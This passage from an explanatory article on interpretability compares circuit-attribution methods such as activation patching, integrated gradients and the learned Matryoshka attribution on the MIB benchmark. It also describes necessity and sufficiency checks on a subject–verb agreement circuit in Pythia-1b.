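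Even exact patches don't give the best ranking. Patching corrupted values into the clean run, one component at a time, scored 1.15, below AttnLRP and ten-step IG. Each patch correctly measures its own effect, but these separate effects don't determine which set of components to keep. MIB patches many components together, and components that can replace each other may have small effects separately but a large effect together. Patching in the opposite direction did no better than chance, probably because these tasks need several components to work together, so restoring just one of them in the corrupted run achieves little.

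At the level of single neurons, plain gradients come much closer to the other methods. The next table averages results from *Matryoshka attribution* for eight agreement and arithmetic tasks on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Faithfulness area | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| IG, 10 steps | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| AttnLRP | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 6.22 | 0.56 |
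| Matryoshka attribution, favouring small circuits | 3.90 | 0.62 |

Attribution patching matched integrated gradients on faithfulness here, though its circuits were less compact. A method's failure on whole layers is therefore weak evidence that it will fail on neurons.

### Learning the ranking

Matryoshka attribution learns its scores by training them. The model's own weights stay fixed, and each component starts with a score of zero. Each training step draws a random budget k, the number of components to keep, and turns the scores sᵢ into weights between 0 and 1:

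αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and c is the number that makes the weights add up to k. Each component then takes a mixture of its own activation, with weight αᵢ, and its activation from the paired prompt, with weight 1 − αᵢ. The model runs with these mixtures, and the gradient of the result adjusts the scores.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. A budget of 1 gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget, so the method learns one ranking that has to work for circuits of all sizes. It is named after Russian dolls because the smaller circuits nest inside the larger ones.

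The method is closely related to IG. After one step of plain gradient descent, its expected scores are IG scores with some parts of the path weighted more than others, minus their average over all components. Further training separates the two methods because it computes gradients with many components already partly patched, so the scores can reflect interactions that a single pass on the intact model would miss. A version without this learning scored 1.33 on faithfulness, about the same as IG, while the trained version scored 2.06. Training used 500 examples with one backward pass each, fewer passes than ten-step IG.

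The gap in faithfulness is far larger for connections between components. On MIB's secret test data, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 and the next best entry scored 1.95. But Matryoshka attribution is trained to maximise the logit difference for random circuit sizes, which is almost exactly what MIB measures. This gives it the same advantage that greedy search had on the insertion test for images.

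Very high scores also may not show faithfulness in the ordinary sense. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the area for connections was 10.59, so the circuits produced on average about ten times the full model's logit difference. Such circuits include the components that favour the right answer and leave out those that oppose it, so they don't reproduce what the model does. Compactness scores can't grow in this way. Ten-step IG still had the highest average compactness for connections, at 0.94 against 0.83, though Matryoshka attribution reached 0.92 when training favoured small budgets.

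Some of the learned rankings transfer to other tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rankings for subtraction, addition and calculating with months all placed the same two attention heads near the top, and a ranking learned on one of these tasks worked well on the others. This is evidence that the method finds components the model uses for arithmetic, rather than just exploiting the details of one test.

### Confirming a shortlist

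Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used RelP to propose components and checked them by intervening on the model. They studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1b, with pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The model has only 128 attention heads, so they intervened on every head directly. It has 131,072 neurons at each position, so they first scored the neurons with RelP on 400 pairs of sentences.

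They measured the gap G between the log-probabilities of the verb that fits the original sentence and the verb that fits its partner. On 192 new pairs, the average gap was 3.48 for the original sentences and −3.48 for their partners. They then made two interventions on the proposed circuit:

necessity = (G − G(averaged)) / G

sufficiency = (G − G(swapped)) / (G − G(partner))

G(averaged) is the gap after setting the circuit's components to their average activations. G(swapped) is the gap after setting them to their activations on the partner sentence, and G(partner) is the gap on the partner sentence itself.

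The final circuit contained one head and 18 neurons. Averaging their activations reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so necessity was 2.72/3.48, or 78%. Swapping their activations changed the gap to −2.29, so sufficiency was 5.77/6.96, or 83%. Intervening on the same head and all the MLP neurons in the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, raised necessity only to 83% and sufficiency to 88%.

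Yao and colleagues started with the top neurons in RelP's ranking and added a few that another method had found, which made 21 candidates. They then dropped three whose removal had little effect, leaving 18. The result shows that the circuit works, but not that RelP could have found it alone. They also describe the circuit as incomplete, since another head and some neurons at the preposition carry part of the signal.

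They also tested the circuit on other kinds of sentences. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, necessity was 73% and sufficiency 82%. But the circuit failed when they added an adverb such as "often" just before the verb. Eight of the 18 neurons act at the last word before the verb, so they may depend on what kind of word it is.

Checks like these are quick once a shortlist exists. On one graphics processor, RelP took about 40 seconds to score all the neurons at one position, and IG took about two minutes. Measuring the necessity or sufficiency of a circuit took one or two seconds. Someone with a new ranking can therefore patch the top components one at a time, then patch the top 10, 20, 40 and so on together, in both directions, to find the smallest set with a large effect. The baseline should be random sets of the same size from the same layers and positions, because patching an early layer can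 disrupt a model regardless of the task.

Finding what the shortlist has missed is harder. Patching a random sample of the remaining components gives an upper limit on how many of them matter. If none of 300 has a noticeable effect, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the remaining components do. But 1% of 131,072 neurons is about 1,300, many times more than the 18 in the circuit. Patching all the remaining components together is a stronger check. If they can still produce the behaviour without the shortlisted components, the shortlist has left out something important.
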